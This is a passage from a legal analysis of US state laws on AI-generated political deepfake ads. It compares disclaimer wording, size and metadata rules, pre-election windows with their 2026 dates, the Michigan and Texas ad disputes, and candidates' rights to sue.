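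The Texas and Florida laws both refer to an "action", so a smaller question is whether changing how a candidate looks counts as one. Dan Patrick's ads put Vikki Goodwin in a shirt with the word "taxes" on it. A prosecutor would have to argue that wearing the shirt, or attending the game in it, was the action.

### The Michigan ads of summer 2026

Two AI ads from Michigan's Republican primary for governor show how hard it can be to judge an ad's realism. Hermani (2026) described both in July in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* In a six-minute ad, businessman Perry Johnson, 78, chases his rival John James to make him agree to a debate, dodges James's punches, and tackles him on a golf course. Johnson then pulls off James's face, which turns out to be a mask worn by Jocelyn Benson, the leading Democrat in the race.

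Nobody who watches Johnson's ad to the end, where he unmasks his opponent, could believe it happened. But someone who saw only five seconds of the fist fight on a phone might believe it, since two candidates in a bitter primary could come to blows. Michigan's election law defines deceptive media as "any image, audio, or video" that meets its tests, but doesn't specify whether a court should judge the whole ad or a part of it. If a supporter posted only the fight, that clip would itself be a video, and the supporter could be liable for distributing it if he knew it was false and meant to deceive voters. Johnson would have a good defence, because the unmasking plainly shows that he isn't trying to pass the ad off as news footage.

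The tractor ad is easier to judge on realism but harder in other ways. Aric Nesbitt, then the Republican leader in the state Senate and a candidate for governor, posted it on June 9, eight weeks before the primary. It shows AI versions of leading Democrats under attack and ends with Governor Gretchen Whitmer on the ground, about to be run over by a tractor (Dailey, 2026, *Nesbitt AI campaign video showing Whitmer and other top Dems getting attacked*). Days earlier, federal prosecutors had charged a man with threatening to kill Whitmer. Nesbitt replied to critics that "the only thing getting run over here is the Whitmer legacy".

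The ad does not meet the election law's test, because a reasonable viewer would not think that Nesbitt had driven a tractor at the governor, however realistic the faces are. The finance act has no such test, so a paid version of the ad would need a notice unless it counted as satire. Nesbitt's campaign included a notice, in which an AI version of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, tells viewers that the video was "generated completely by artificial intelligence" and "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur". The first phrase follows the finance act and the second follows the election law, so the campaign seems to have protected itself under both.

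People's complaint was that the ad encouraged violence, which the label did not address. State Representative Penelope Tsernoglou, who sponsored the legislation, told Bridge Michigan that its drafters "hadn't even considered" this and that she would want to look at it again. Neither Michigan law treats violence as a reason to require a label or ban an ad. A prosecutor who thought the ad was a threat would need to use a different statute.

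### What the maker knew and intended

Michigan's finance act and Wisconsin's label rule apply regardless of the campaign's purpose, although Wisconsin penalises only intentional violations. Florida's rule applies only if the maker created the content to injure a candidate or to deceive people about a ballot issue. A video of a candidate rescuing children from a flood that never happened would need a label in Wisconsin, but probably not in Florida, because it flatters the candidate and harms nobody else.

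Violations of Michigan's election law are much harder to prove. The distributor must know that the media falsely represents someone, and must intend both to harm a candidate's reputation or chances and to change votes by deceiving people into thinking the depicted event was real. Both results must be reasonably likely. A candidate who asks a court for a permanent injunction must prove the distributor's knowledge by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

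New York relaxed its standard within months of adopting it. The 2024 budget required a disclosure from anyone who "knows or should know" that a political communication contains materially deceptive media. *NY S09678* (2024) replaced those words with "has actual knowledge". Under the old wording, a consultant who bought a suspicious clip and asked no questions could have broken the law. Now the state has to show that he knew the clip was deceptive. City & State reported that Bruce Blakeman, a Republican candidate for governor, initially posted an AI video imitating the voices of Governor Kathy Hochul and another elected official without a disclaimer. A campaign that ordered such a video could hardly deny knowing that the voices were fake, but a volunteer who passed it on might not have known.

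### Paid ads, ordinary posts and who is responsible

Michigan's finance act covers "any paid advertisement", and its examples include display ads, search marketing and sponsorships. These examples suggest that "paid" means paying to place an ad, so a campaign could argue that a video it posts free on its own page needs no notice, even if it paid a studio to make it. Nesbitt put the tractor video on his campaign's Facebook page. Hermani linked to Johnson's video in Facebook's library of ads, which suggests that Johnson's campaign paid to promote it. The election law has no payment requirement, so it also covers free posts.

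Whether Louisiana's law covers a communication depends more on the message than on the money. The law applies if the communication expressly supports or opposes a candidate, or if the only reasonable conclusion is that it is an appeal for a vote in a specific election. A court must consider how soon the election was, so a fake confession with no slogan might be covered in October but not in March.

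The laws also put the duty on different people:

- In California, it falls on a political committee that "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" the ad, according to the California Legislature's *Government Code section 84514*.
- In Florida, the criminal penalty applies to whoever the ad's other disclaimers identify as paying for, sponsoring or approving it.
- New York's duty extends to any person or organisation that distributes or publishes the communication with actual knowledge.
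- Minnesota's ban covers people who spread a deepfake and people who sign a contract to have it spread, so a campaign can't avoid it by hiring an advertising agency.

### Exemptions for satire, news and platforms

Maryland's law and Michigan's finance act both exempt satire and parody, but neither defines the terms. Before a ruling, nobody could be sure whether the Nesbitt campaign's tractor video counted as satire. If it didn't, leaving out the notice would have violated the finance act, so adding it was the safer choice.

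Florida, Louisiana, Minnesota, Texas and Wisconsin have no satire exemption written into their election deepfake laws. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Bridge Michigan that satire and parody "are protected no matter what", but that protection comes from the Constitution, and a campaign may have to go to court to get it. In some states, as MultiState points out, a realism test keeps obvious parody outside the law. Wisconsin has no such test, so a cartoonish AI video of a candidate riding a dragon still needs a label there, unless the state's ethics commission grants one of the limited exceptions the law allows.

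A realism test protects obvious jokes better than deadpan ones. Satire often works by sounding almost right, and a deadpan parody of a candidate's speech might fool many people. Maryland's law would still exempt it. In Minnesota, its maker would have to argue either that a reasonable person would have recognized the parody or that it was not meant to affect the election.

News organisations need protection because they show fakes to expose them. Michigan's finance act exempts a broadcaster that airs an AI ad in a genuine news programme, if the broadcast makes clear that the ad does not accurately represent the person's speech or conduct. Maryland has a similar rule for broadcasters and another for websites and newspapers. Minnesota has no news exemption, but a reporter who debunks a fake normally does not intend to injure a candidate or influence the result.

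States differ in how they protect stations that sell airtime. Michigan's finance act exempts stations that are paid to run the ad. Maryland protects a paid broadcaster only if it made a good-faith effort to establish that the ad was not a deceptive deepfake. Minnesota's exception is narrower still, applying only when the deepfake comes from a candidate and federal law requires the station to carry it. Louisiana exempts media companies that had no input into or control over the ad.

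These laws mostly don't cover online platforms. Maryland exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, while California and Wisconsin state that their laws leave Section 230 unchanged. Michigan's finance act exempts a website or periodical that routinely carries news and commentary if it gives advertisers a written policy requiring the AI notice.

### The prohibition laws of Maryland, Minnesota and Texas

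In these three states, a campaign has to ask whether it may run the ad at all.

Maryland's offence has the most parts. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), a person commits it only if they create, use or spread a realistic deepfake to produce "materially false information". They must act knowingly or with reckless disregard, and with one of several aims, such as influencing how someone votes, misrepresenting voting procedures or persuading people to sign a petition. They must also cause or intend harm to a voter, potential voter or petition through the deepfake. The law does not define this harm.

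An earlier version of the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 141* had no harm requirement. Legislators later added one, but the candidate is not among those whose harm counts. A deepfake of the governor saying that the polls have closed clearly harms a voter who then stays at home. Harm is harder to establish when the deepfake shows a candidate confessing to bribery. A prosecutor would argue that tricking someone into changing a vote is itself a harm. The defence would answer that harm must mean something more, because the law already requires false information and an improper aim, and the legislature would otherwise have had no reason to add it. If the defence is right, the law may not cover the kind of fake that candidates fear most.

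Minnesota's simpler offence applies to a person who spreads a deepfake without the consent of the person depicted, knows or recklessly ignores that it is a deepfake, and intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. The act must also fall within the law's time limits. The law does not require that the deepfake harm voters or change any votes.

The Texas *Election Code* makes it an offence to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, and the maker must have created it "with the intent to deceive". The offence does not cover people who only share someone else's fake, nor does it cover still images or audio. A Texas Legislature bill that failed in 2025 would have extended it to images, audio and written text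 made or modified with generative AI.

Although a label is no defence in these states, it could still help a defendant. A campaign that wrote "AI-generated" in large letters across a Texas video could cite the label as evidence that it did not intend to deceive. In Minnesota, it could argue that no reasonable person would believe a clip with such a label. Neither argument is certain to work, especially if most viewers saw the clip without sound or with the words cropped out.

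### One ad under three laws

Suppose Karen Holt is running for a state senate seat against Paul Brandt. Twenty days before the general election, after absentee voting has started, her committee pays for a radio ad. In it, an AI clone of Brandt's voice tells a donor that he will close the county hospital. Brandt never said this and did not consent to the ad. Holt's committee knows the voice is fake and wants listeners to think it is real. The ad ends by asking people to vote for Holt.

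Wisconsin's AI law allows the committee to run the ad, however realistic the voice, if the words "Contains content generated by AI" come at the beginning and the end. But under the same act, a label does not protect against other laws. A Wisconsin statute from 1973, which Power lists as potentially applicable to AI, forbids knowingly making a false representation about a candidate to affect voting. Brandt could complain under that statute even if the label complied with the AI law.

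In Minnesota, running the ad is a crime with or without the label. In Texas, the deepfake offence does not apply because the ad has no video. However, another part of the same Texas section makes it an offence to knowingly represent that a campaign communication comes from someone other than its true source. Holt's committee could break that rule if its script had the cloned Brandt claim to have paid for the ad.

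Small changes to the ad produce different answers:

| Version of the ad | Wisconsin AI law | Minnesota | Texas deepfake offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice of Brandt on the radio | Label | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Realistic video of Brandt saying the same words | Label | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Realistic AI photo of Brandt locking the hospital, on a printed flyer | No label | Forbidden | Not covered |
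| Video of Brandt as a giant who eats the hospital | Label | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Realistic video of Holt saving patients from a fire that never happened | Label | Not covered, because Holt consented | Forbidden if she meant to deceive |

The last version doesn't attack anyone, but Texas could still prosecute Holt for it. The state's law covers deceptive videos meant to influence the result of an election, and it has no exception for candidates who make deepfakes of themselves.

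## Writing a disclaimer that satisfies the law

A campaign can't use the same AI disclaimer in every state. Some states prescribe exact words and font sizes, while others give only general guidance, according to MultiState. A few also require information inside the video file. In a state with exact rules, a campaign can disclose that it used AI and still break the law by using the wrong words or type size.

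### Required wording

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024), the Florida Legislature's *Committee Substitute for House Bill No. 919* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) and the Utah Code's *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024) all fix the wording:

- **California:** "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence."
- **Florida:** "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)."
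- **Colorado:** The sentence opens with "This video has been edited and". The rest of it reads "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful." The campaign replaces "video" with "image", "audio" or "multimedia" where necessary.
- **Utah:** The written label depends on what AI produced. It is "This video content generated by AI" for moving pictures, "This image generated by AI" for a still, "This audio content generated by AI" for sound alone, and "This content generated by AI" for pictures and sound together. A radio ad needs the spoken words "Contains content generated by AI."
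- **Wisconsin:** Radio ads need the same spoken words as in Utah.

Colorado's required sentence does not mention AI, although the law covers only AI-generated content. The word "edited" is also a poor description of a video that AI generated entirely. A campaign might prefer "AI made this video", which is shorter and more accurate, but that would not meet the requirement.

Utah's system gives viewers more detail but is easier to get wrong. If an editor replaces an actor's voice with a cloned one just before release, a label that was correct for the pictures alone will be wrong.

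### Size, time and placement

California's rules depend on who pays for the ad. When a candidate or party buys its own television ad, the disclaimer must stay on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4 percent of the screen's height. Other political committees must put it in white on a solid black panel across the bottom third of the screen, or the bottom quarter if they have no major donors to list. The panel must stay up for five seconds in an ad of 30 seconds or less and for ten seconds in a longer one. On flyers, the disclaimer must be in 10-point type.

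California's rules are looser online. On a small banner ad, a committee can replace the notices with the question "Who funded this ad?" and a link, which appears to let it move the AI disclaimer to another page. The online format rules also exempt social media ads that cost nothing but staff time, unless the account exists only for political advertising. A campaign could therefore argue that a deepfake made by an employee and posted on social media needs no label.

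Florida requires the label on a video ad to stay readable throughout and to take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height. If the ad has sound, it must also include a spoken notice of at least three seconds at the beginning or end. In printed ads, the notice must be in 12-point bold type. Online, viewers must be able to see the label without taking any action. The notice on the Ossoff video would have failed that last rule because a caption hid it from phone viewers.

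Colorado requires the label's type to be at least as large as the largest other text in the ad, so if one frame has a huge slogan, the label must be at least that large. An earlier version of the California bill had the same rule, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, but the enacted text omits it.

For audio, Colorado requires the notice at both the beginning and the end, and at least once a minute in anything longer than two minutes. The speaker has to match the pitch, speed, language and volume of most of the ad. The language rule is hard to apply to a Spanish radio ad because the statute gives the notice's wording only in English. Reading it in both languages would be the cautious choice.

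Utah also requires the spoken notice at both the beginning and the end of an audio ad, whereas California and Florida accept either. Carlton Fields' *Is AI Asking for Your Vote?*, a law firm's survey of these statutes, raises the question of what happens if someone hangs up on an automated call before the disclosure plays. Putting the notice at the start avoids most of that problem.

Utah requires the written label to be legible and to stay visible throughout every part of the ad that contains AI material, but it sets no type size. These rules suit screens better than paper, and a bill in the Utah Legislature (2026) proposed a separate disclosure for printed political ads.

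### One 30-second ad in three states

Suppose a political committee that no candidate or party controls makes a 30-second television ad for the governors' races in California, Colorado and Florida. The three versions differ only in the candidate they target. In each, an AI clone of the candidate confesses to taking a bribe, and the committee runs the ad in October to damage that candidate. The picture is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The largest caption has capital letters 86 pixels tall, or 8 percent of the picture's height.

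| Requirement | California | Colorado | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter height | 43 pixels (4%) | 86 pixels, to match the caption | 43 pixels (4%), on a cautious reading |
| Time on screen | 5 seconds, at the start or end | No minimum stated | All 30 seconds |
| Background | Black panel, up to a third of the screen | None specified | None specified |
| Spoken notice | None | Unclear; if required, at both ends | 3 seconds, at the start or end |
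| Information in the file | None | Disclaimer, AI tool, date and time | None |

No single sentence works in all three states. The committee could put all three sentences on screen together, but they would cover nearly the whole picture. In Arial type, Colorado's sentence would run to about four lines and cover half the picture. Florida's would take two lines, or about 13 percent, and California's panel would take another third.

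Smaller captions would help a lot. If the committee halved its largest caption to 43 pixels, Colorado's sentence would shrink to two lines and the three notices would cover about 60 percent of the picture. That would be legal but ugly, so a separate version for each state would be more sensible.

The requirements for the soundtrack are less clear. Colorado has one set of rules for a "visual communication" and another for an "audio communication", but neither the statute nor the Colorado Department of State's *Deepfake Guidance Document* specifies which applies to a video with sound. If both apply, a narrator has to read an 18-word sentence twice, which takes about 14 of the ad's 30 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace.

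A uniform federal label would be simpler. In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed requiring either the words "AI Disclaimer" or an "AI" symbol similar to the copyright sign, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). The symbol would fit on any screen. But the committee would have to add a fourth label unless federal law also displaced the state rules.

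### Metadata rules in Colorado and Utah

*Metadata* is information stored with a file that viewers don't normally see, such as the date a camera took a photo. Colorado requires a deepfake's metadata to include the disclaimer, the tool that created the deepfake, and the date and time of its creation. The disclaimer must also be permanent or hard to remove "to the extent technically feasible".

Utah's rule applies only to online ads. The file must carry a tamper-evident record of who first created the content, who changed it later and whether generative AI produced or modified its substance. Utah doesn't require the name of the tool or the date. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Washington as another state that requires labels in metadata.

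Campaigns can create such a record with Content Credentials, a technical standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. Software attaches a history to the file and adds a cryptographic signature based on the contents. If someone later alters the video or the history, the signature no longer matches, and software can detect the change. But C2PA acknowledges that the standard doesn't stop someone from removing the whole record. The standard therefore suits Utah's rule, which requires evidence of tampering, better than Colorado's, which calls for permanence.

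Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and an ordinary upload can remove it too. Social media platforms often convert uploaded videos into their own formats, and *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) explains that this re-encoding may not preserve the metadata.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested this with a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora. The reporters confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials and posted it to eight major platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

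That was a single clip, but a larger audit had similar results. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded material from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They found in September 2026 that platforms still commonly stripped the records. A platform can read the record before discarding it and add its own label, but the four platforms did so for only 61 percent of the uploads that carried standard markings.

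The results also vary by platform. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, based on more than 200 AI images and videos, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. This is partly because platforms don't all look for the same markings. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's version of the C2PA record but missed Google's. A campaign therefore can't rely on a platform's automatic label in place of the one the law requires.

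It is unclear whether a campaign breaks Colorado's law when a platform deletes the metadata. The statute refers to the metadata "of the communication", which could mean the file the campaign uploaded or the copy voters watch. The campaign would argue that it couldn't feasibly make the record survive, but the feasibility clause qualifies the permanence rule, and the state's guidance omits that clause. An investigator who downloads the public copy probably won't find the metadata, so the campaign should keep the original file and proof of what it uploaded.

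It could also add an invisible watermark, a signal embedded in the picture or sound itself. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a good watermark survives more changes than metadata does and can point back to the missing record.

Starting January 1, 2027, two months after the midterms, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) and the California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing standard provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. Utah's rule may still leave a gap, because the data it protects excludes anything that could identify a particular user, while the state's election law requires the creator's identity. The new Utah law also protects digital signatures, so the creator's name might be preserved in one.

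### Common ways a label fails

Many mistakes come from treating the label as a design choice. Enlarging the slogan on an ad's last frame can make an unchanged label too small under Colorado law, and adding one second to a 30-second ad can make a California committee's label too brief. Colorado sets no minimum display time, so a campaign could argue that a one-second flash of large type complies, though a hearing officer might not find it "clear and conspicuous".

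A joking disclaimer is also risky where the statute prescribes the wording. One example is a Colorado video that shows a state senator as a grocery clerk. Wilson (2026), in *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law*, describes its label as a small quip about human cashiers.

A notice about who paid for an ad doesn't replace an AI disclaimer. One of Bruce Blakeman's AI ads in New York carried the words "paid for by Blakeman for New York" throughout, but Goldin found no mention of AI in it. Florida's statute explicitly requires the AI disclaimer in addition to any other disclaimer.

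Even a correct label can disappear when other people repost the ad. California lets a committee show the label at just the beginning or end of a video, where anyone can trim it off. Florida requires the label to run throughout, so it survives trimming, but someone who crops a widescreen video for a phone may cut off both ends of the text. A campaign that wants its label to survive reposting should keep it on screen the whole time and close to the candidate's face.

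Whether a person who removes the label is responsible depends on the state. California requires only the committee behind the ad to label it, so the rule doesn't apply to a supporter who reposts a trimmed copy. Colorado's rule applies to anyone who distributes an unlabelled deepfake during the restricted period while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the candidate never said or did what it shows.

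### What viewers can't learn from a label

An AI disclaimer describes how someone made an ad, but it doesn't help viewers decide whether the ad's accusation is true. In the bribery example, a viewer who reads California's label learns that AI generated or altered something, but not whether the candidate took a bribe.

The same California disclaimer would fit both Ossoff's invented speech and the Talarico ad, which uses real posts. Colorado's wording is more useful because it warns that the speech or conduct only appears authentic. But a fake confession can describe a bribe that really happened, and on the Talarico ad the same warning might lead viewers to doubt genuine posts. Metadata has the same limit, since a valid record of a file's origin doesn't prove that its content is true.

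As in Wisconsin, a correct label doesn't protect a campaign from other claims. Utah Code provides that a labelled ad can still lead to civil or criminal liability under other laws. The Colorado General Assembly likewise preserved criminal liability for knowingly or recklessly spreading a false statement about a candidate through a deepfake. If the bribery accusation is false, the candidate may therefore have a defamation claim against the committee even if the ad is correctly labelled.

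## Counting the days in the pre-election window

According to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025), 28 states had enacted laws on political deepfakes by July 2025, and 18 of those laws applied only within a set number of days of an election. An ad that needs an AI disclaimer in October may therefore not need one in July.

Legislators have a practical reason to limit the period these laws cover. Public Citizen warns of a fake that comes out days or hours before an election "with no time to debunk it". A candidate faked in spring has months to respond, so the state has a weaker case for restricting the video at that point. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), which is critical of these laws, lists a limited period among the provisions that narrow them, alongside intent requirements and satire exemptions.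 Judges consider how narrow a law is when they weigh it against the right to free speech.

### The windows and their 2026 dates

The table converts the main windows to dates for the general election of November 3, 2026.

| Law | Window | First day before the 2026 general election |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, Maryland, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | None; applies all year | – |
| California AB 2355; Michigan finance act | None; applies all year | – |
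| Louisiana | No fixed period, but timing helps decide whether an ad is an appeal for a vote | – |
| Tennessee | All year for fakes of incumbents, a limited period for fakes of challengers | Depends on the candidate |
| Hawaii (struck down) | First working day of February in even years until the general election | February 2 |
| California AB 2839 (blocked) | 120 days | July 6 |
| Alabama, Arizona, Michigan election law, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Vermont | 90 days | August 5 |
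| Colorado | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | August 5 |
| New Mexico | 30 days before a primary, 60 before a general election | September 4 |
| Montana | 60 days, for certain elections | September 4, where it applies |
| Minnesota | From the start of absentee voting; also 90 days before a party's nominating convention | September 18 |
| Kentucky | 45 days | September 19 |
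| Texas | 30 days | October 4 |

MultiState found that 90 days is the most common period. The Alabama Legislature's *HB172* (2024) uses it, and so does Mississippi's law, according to the law firm Orrick. A staff survey for the Wyoming Legislature (2024) lists the same period for all elections in Arizona and a shorter one for primaries in Colorado.

Bills can change before they become law, so a figure from an early news report may be wrong. R Street reported a 90-day window for Vermont's bill in 2025, and State and Federal Communications (2026) reported the same window for the signed law. For Kentucky, R Street reported 45 days when SB 4 had passed both chambers and was waiting for the governor's signature, so the enacted law should have the same window.

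Minnesota legislators changed the state's window in 2024. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) gives the original 2023 rule, 90 days before an election. A campaign relying on that rule would have expected the ban to begin on August 5, 2026, more than six weeks too early for the general election. It could also have missed the separate period before a party convention.

A definition may also contain a time limit. Idaho's law applies to an "electioneering communication", a term that campaign finance laws often define by the number of days before an election. Federal law, for example, uses it for certain broadcast ads in the 30 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. A lawyer who reads only the main rule in a statute could wrongly conclude that it applies all year.

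### Counting back from election day

The count for a pre-election window runs backwards from the day before the election. For the 2026 general election, November 2 is day 1 and August 5 is day 90, the first day of a 90-day window. A campaign that counts election day as day 1 would start the window on August 6, and may publish an unlabelled fake on August 5 thinking this is still allowed. One day can matter, as in Colorado, where someone filed a complaint on the 90th day.

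Each election, including a primary, has its own window. Michigan's election law covers the 90 days before an election. The window for the August 4, 2026, primary opened on May 6, and the window for the November 3 general election opened on August 5, the day after the primary. The law therefore applied without a break from May 6 until November 3. Aric Nesbitt's tractor ad of June 9 appeared during the first window, so its timing did not exempt it.

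Colorado's first window ran from May 1 to the primary on June 30, and its second opened on August 5. In the five weeks between them, a campaign could release an unlabelled fake of a newly chosen nominee without breaking the deepfake law.

### Votes cast before a window opens

A window that counts back from election day can open after people have started voting. Federal law requires states to send ballots at least 45 days before a federal election to military and overseas voters who have requested them by then. In 2026 that deadline was September 19.

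| Date in 2026 | What began |
|---|---|
| August 5 | 90-day windows |
| September 4 | 60-day windows |
| September 18 | Absentee voting in Minnesota, and with it the state's ban |
| September 19 | Kentucky's 45-day window; also the deadline for sending military and overseas ballots |
| October 4 | The Texas 30-day window |
| October 19 | In-person early voting in Texas |
| November 3 | Election day |

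A Texan serving abroad could have received a ballot, watched a deepfake and voted before the state's law applied. Texans who voted in person were better protected, because the law's window opened 15 days before the early voting sites did. But someone who voted when the sites opened on October 19 had half as many days of protection as someone who waited the full 30 days until election day.

Minnesota's ban begins when absentee voting does, so no one can vote before it takes effect. Under the Texas rule, Minnesota residents could have voted for 16 days before the ban began. Minnesota's rule still doesn't cover a fake that people see in August and remember when their ballots arrive in September.

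### Vikki Goodwin's complaint against Dan Patrick

The most public dispute over a pre-election window in 2026 came from Texas. Over Labor Day weekend, September 5 to 7, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick posted an AI ad on his social media accounts mocking three Democratic candidates, the San Antonio Current reported. The ad shows his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a University of Texas football game. As the crowd chants "Texas", the fake Goodwin says they should chant "taxes" instead and proposes taxes on soda, brisket and happiness, and a "nostalgia surcharge". A fake James Talarico eats tofu at a different game.

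On Saturday, September 19, Goodwin filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office about two ads that used AI videos of her, according to *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026). In an affidavit, she swore that she had not done or said what the video showed, and accused Patrick of posting it to deceive Texans. Both ads stayed public until Patrick's campaign took them down the next day.

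The Texas offence covers only videos "published or distributed within 30 days of an election". Counted back from election day, November 3, the window opened on October 4, two weeks after the ads came down. Goodwin argued, as Walker also reported, that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting on October 19. By that count, the window opened on September 19, the day she filed.

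Her reading fits the purpose of the law. A fake can mislead someone who votes on October 19 as easily as someone who votes on November 3, and the legislature presumably wanted to protect both. But Patrick's reading seems stronger. The statute refers to an election and does not mention early voting, and courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because people should be able to know in advance what is a crime. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have settled the point by starting the period "90 days before the date of the election", but it never became law.

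Goodwin's reading has a second problem. Patrick posted the football ad at least 12 days before September 19, so even by her count he first published it too early to fall within the window. She could argue that leaving it online for another day was a new act of publication, or she could count back from the first postal ballots, which her affidavit also mentioned. Thirty days before September 19, the federal deadline for military and overseas ballots, is August 20, and a window that opened then would cover the posting. But a campaign would then need to know when officials would mail the first ballots to know when publishing such an ad would become a crime.

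Allen Blakemore, the spokesman for Patrick's campaign, said that it had not published or distributed the videos within 30 days of the election, and he called them "an obvious parody produced to entertain". Texas has no satire exemption, so the parody defence depends on whether the campaign had an "intent to deceive". The happiness tax helps Patrick because few viewers would take it for a real proposal. A prosecutor would have to argue that the soda tax could pass for one, and that the jokes around it don't show what Patrick intended.

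Taking the ads down is weak evidence of guilt, although Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto, said it "seems like an admission of guilt". A campaign that believed the ads were lawful in September would also have had good reason to remove them before October 4. News outlets had reported no charges by early December, but the videos disappeared from Patrick's account within a day of the complaint, long before any court could have ruled on it.

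In a state with a 60-day window, the law would have applied from September 4, the day before that weekend began, and the case would have been about parody and intent instead.

### Fakes posted early and left online

A video posted in July is usually still online in October. Whether a state's deepfake law then applies to it depends on which event must fall inside the pre-election window.

Alabama's law applies only if "the distribution occurs within 90 days before an election", so it doesn't matter when someone made the fake or when a campaign booked the airtime. If a campaign signs a contract in July for television ads that air in September, the law applies because the distribution happens in September. The law should also apply to an online ad that the campaign pays to keep showing after August 5. It is less clear whether it covers an ordinary post that the campaign put up in July and left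 alone. Colorado, Minnesota and Mississippi also regulate distributing or disseminating a fake, so the same question can arise there.

A candidate would argue that a video left online keeps reaching new viewers, and that a campaign able to delete it in seconds is choosing to keep distributing it. The campaign would answer that it distributed the video once, on the day it posted it. It could cite defamation law, in which most American courts treat an online article as published only when it first appears. But a court might not extend that rule to election ads, because the rule exists to stop the deadline for suing from restarting with every reader.

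In Texas, the campaign has a further argument from the same chapter of the Election Code. The rule on identifying who paid for a political ad forbids a person to "continue to use" an ad that lacks the required notice. It also requires someone who learns that campaign signs lack the notice to make a good-faith attempt to remove or correct them, but doesn't require anyone to recover printed flyers. The deepfake provision has no similar language about material already in circulation. A court could infer that legislators knew how to cover such material and chose not to. Under that reading, Patrick could have left his ads up until election day.

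Reposting a video is riskier than leaving it up. If a campaign shares its own July video again in October, or starts paying to promote it, it has acted again inside the window. A supporter who reposts the video may be liable in Colorado but not under the Texas deepfake offence. In Texas, the video's creator could be liable if he caused the repost, for example by asking supporters to share it, but probably not if they shared it on their own.

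A cautious campaign would label or remove old fakes before the window opens. That doesn't help with copies other people have saved, or with voters who have already seen the video. PolitiFact reported that Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content against Talarico. They came out almost six months before the election.

Some Texas legislators have tried to abolish the window. In November 2024 Mary González introduced *H.B. No. 401*, which would have deleted the words "within 30 days of an election" and left the rest of the offence unchanged. It failed in June 2025. Talarico's *H.B. No. 2795* proposed the same deletion and a new offence for altered images, and it did not become law either. Without the window, Goodwin would not have needed to argue about early voting. But the offence would have restricted political videos all year, which is harder to justify than a ban lasting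 a month. Under Talarico's bill, a prosecutor would also still have had to prove that the ads mocking him in 2026 were intended to deceive.

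## Who may sue, whom they may sue and what they can win

A candidate depicted in an ad that breaks a state's deepfake law may have no right to sue. Where candidates can sue, some can win damages, legal fees and an order against the ad, while others can win only a judge's statement that the recording is fake.

### How many states let candidates sue

In most states, a candidate depicted in an ad can probably sue whoever paid for or sponsored it, as the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* in June 2026. But the firm overstated what candidates can win when it wrote that they can sue "to get it taken down".

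Thirty states have an election-specific deepfake law that is at least partly enforceable. At least 14 of them let a depicted candidate sue under that law: Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Idaho, Indiana, Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota, Montana, New York, Tennessee, Utah and Washington.

Mississippi and California may also let candidates sue. In November 2024 the R Street Institute listed Mississippi among the states where both officials and the person depicted can seek an injunction. It wrongly included Oregon in the same group, so the Mississippi listing needs to be checked against the state's code. California's older statute lets candidates sue, if it is still in force.

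At most 11 of the 14 states offer the remedy that Wiley Rein describes, an order to take the ad down. A candidate in Arizona can get only a declaration, and one in Kentucky can get an order to add a label. For Utah, *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation* (Wangen, 2024) lists a fine of up to $1,000 per violation and attorney fees.

In at least three states, only public authorities can enforce the law:

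- **Maryland:** Wiley Rein names it as a state with no private right of action.
- **Oregon:** The secretary of state can sue. The attorney general takes over if the case involves the secretary, a candidate for that office or their supporters. The statute makes this "the exclusive remedy" for a violation.
- **Texas:** The deepfake offence is purely criminal. A candidate can report it, as Vikki Goodwin did, but can't sue under it.

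### Ten private rights of action compared

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Most deepfake laws require clear and convincing evidence on at least one point. That means the point must be "highly probable or reasonably certain", according to an Arizona House of Representatives summary of that state's bill.

| State | Who may sue | Who can be sued | Injunction | Damages | Legal fees | What needs clear and convincing proof |
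|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Depicted person, injured candidate, voters' group, attorney general | Anyone who violates the law | Permanent | No | Winning plaintiff; defendant if the suit is frivolous | The defendant knew the media was false |
| Arizona | Impersonated candidate or citizen | For paid ads, whoever originated, ordered, placed or paid for them | Not for candidates | Not for candidates | None stated | The whole case, for an early declaration |
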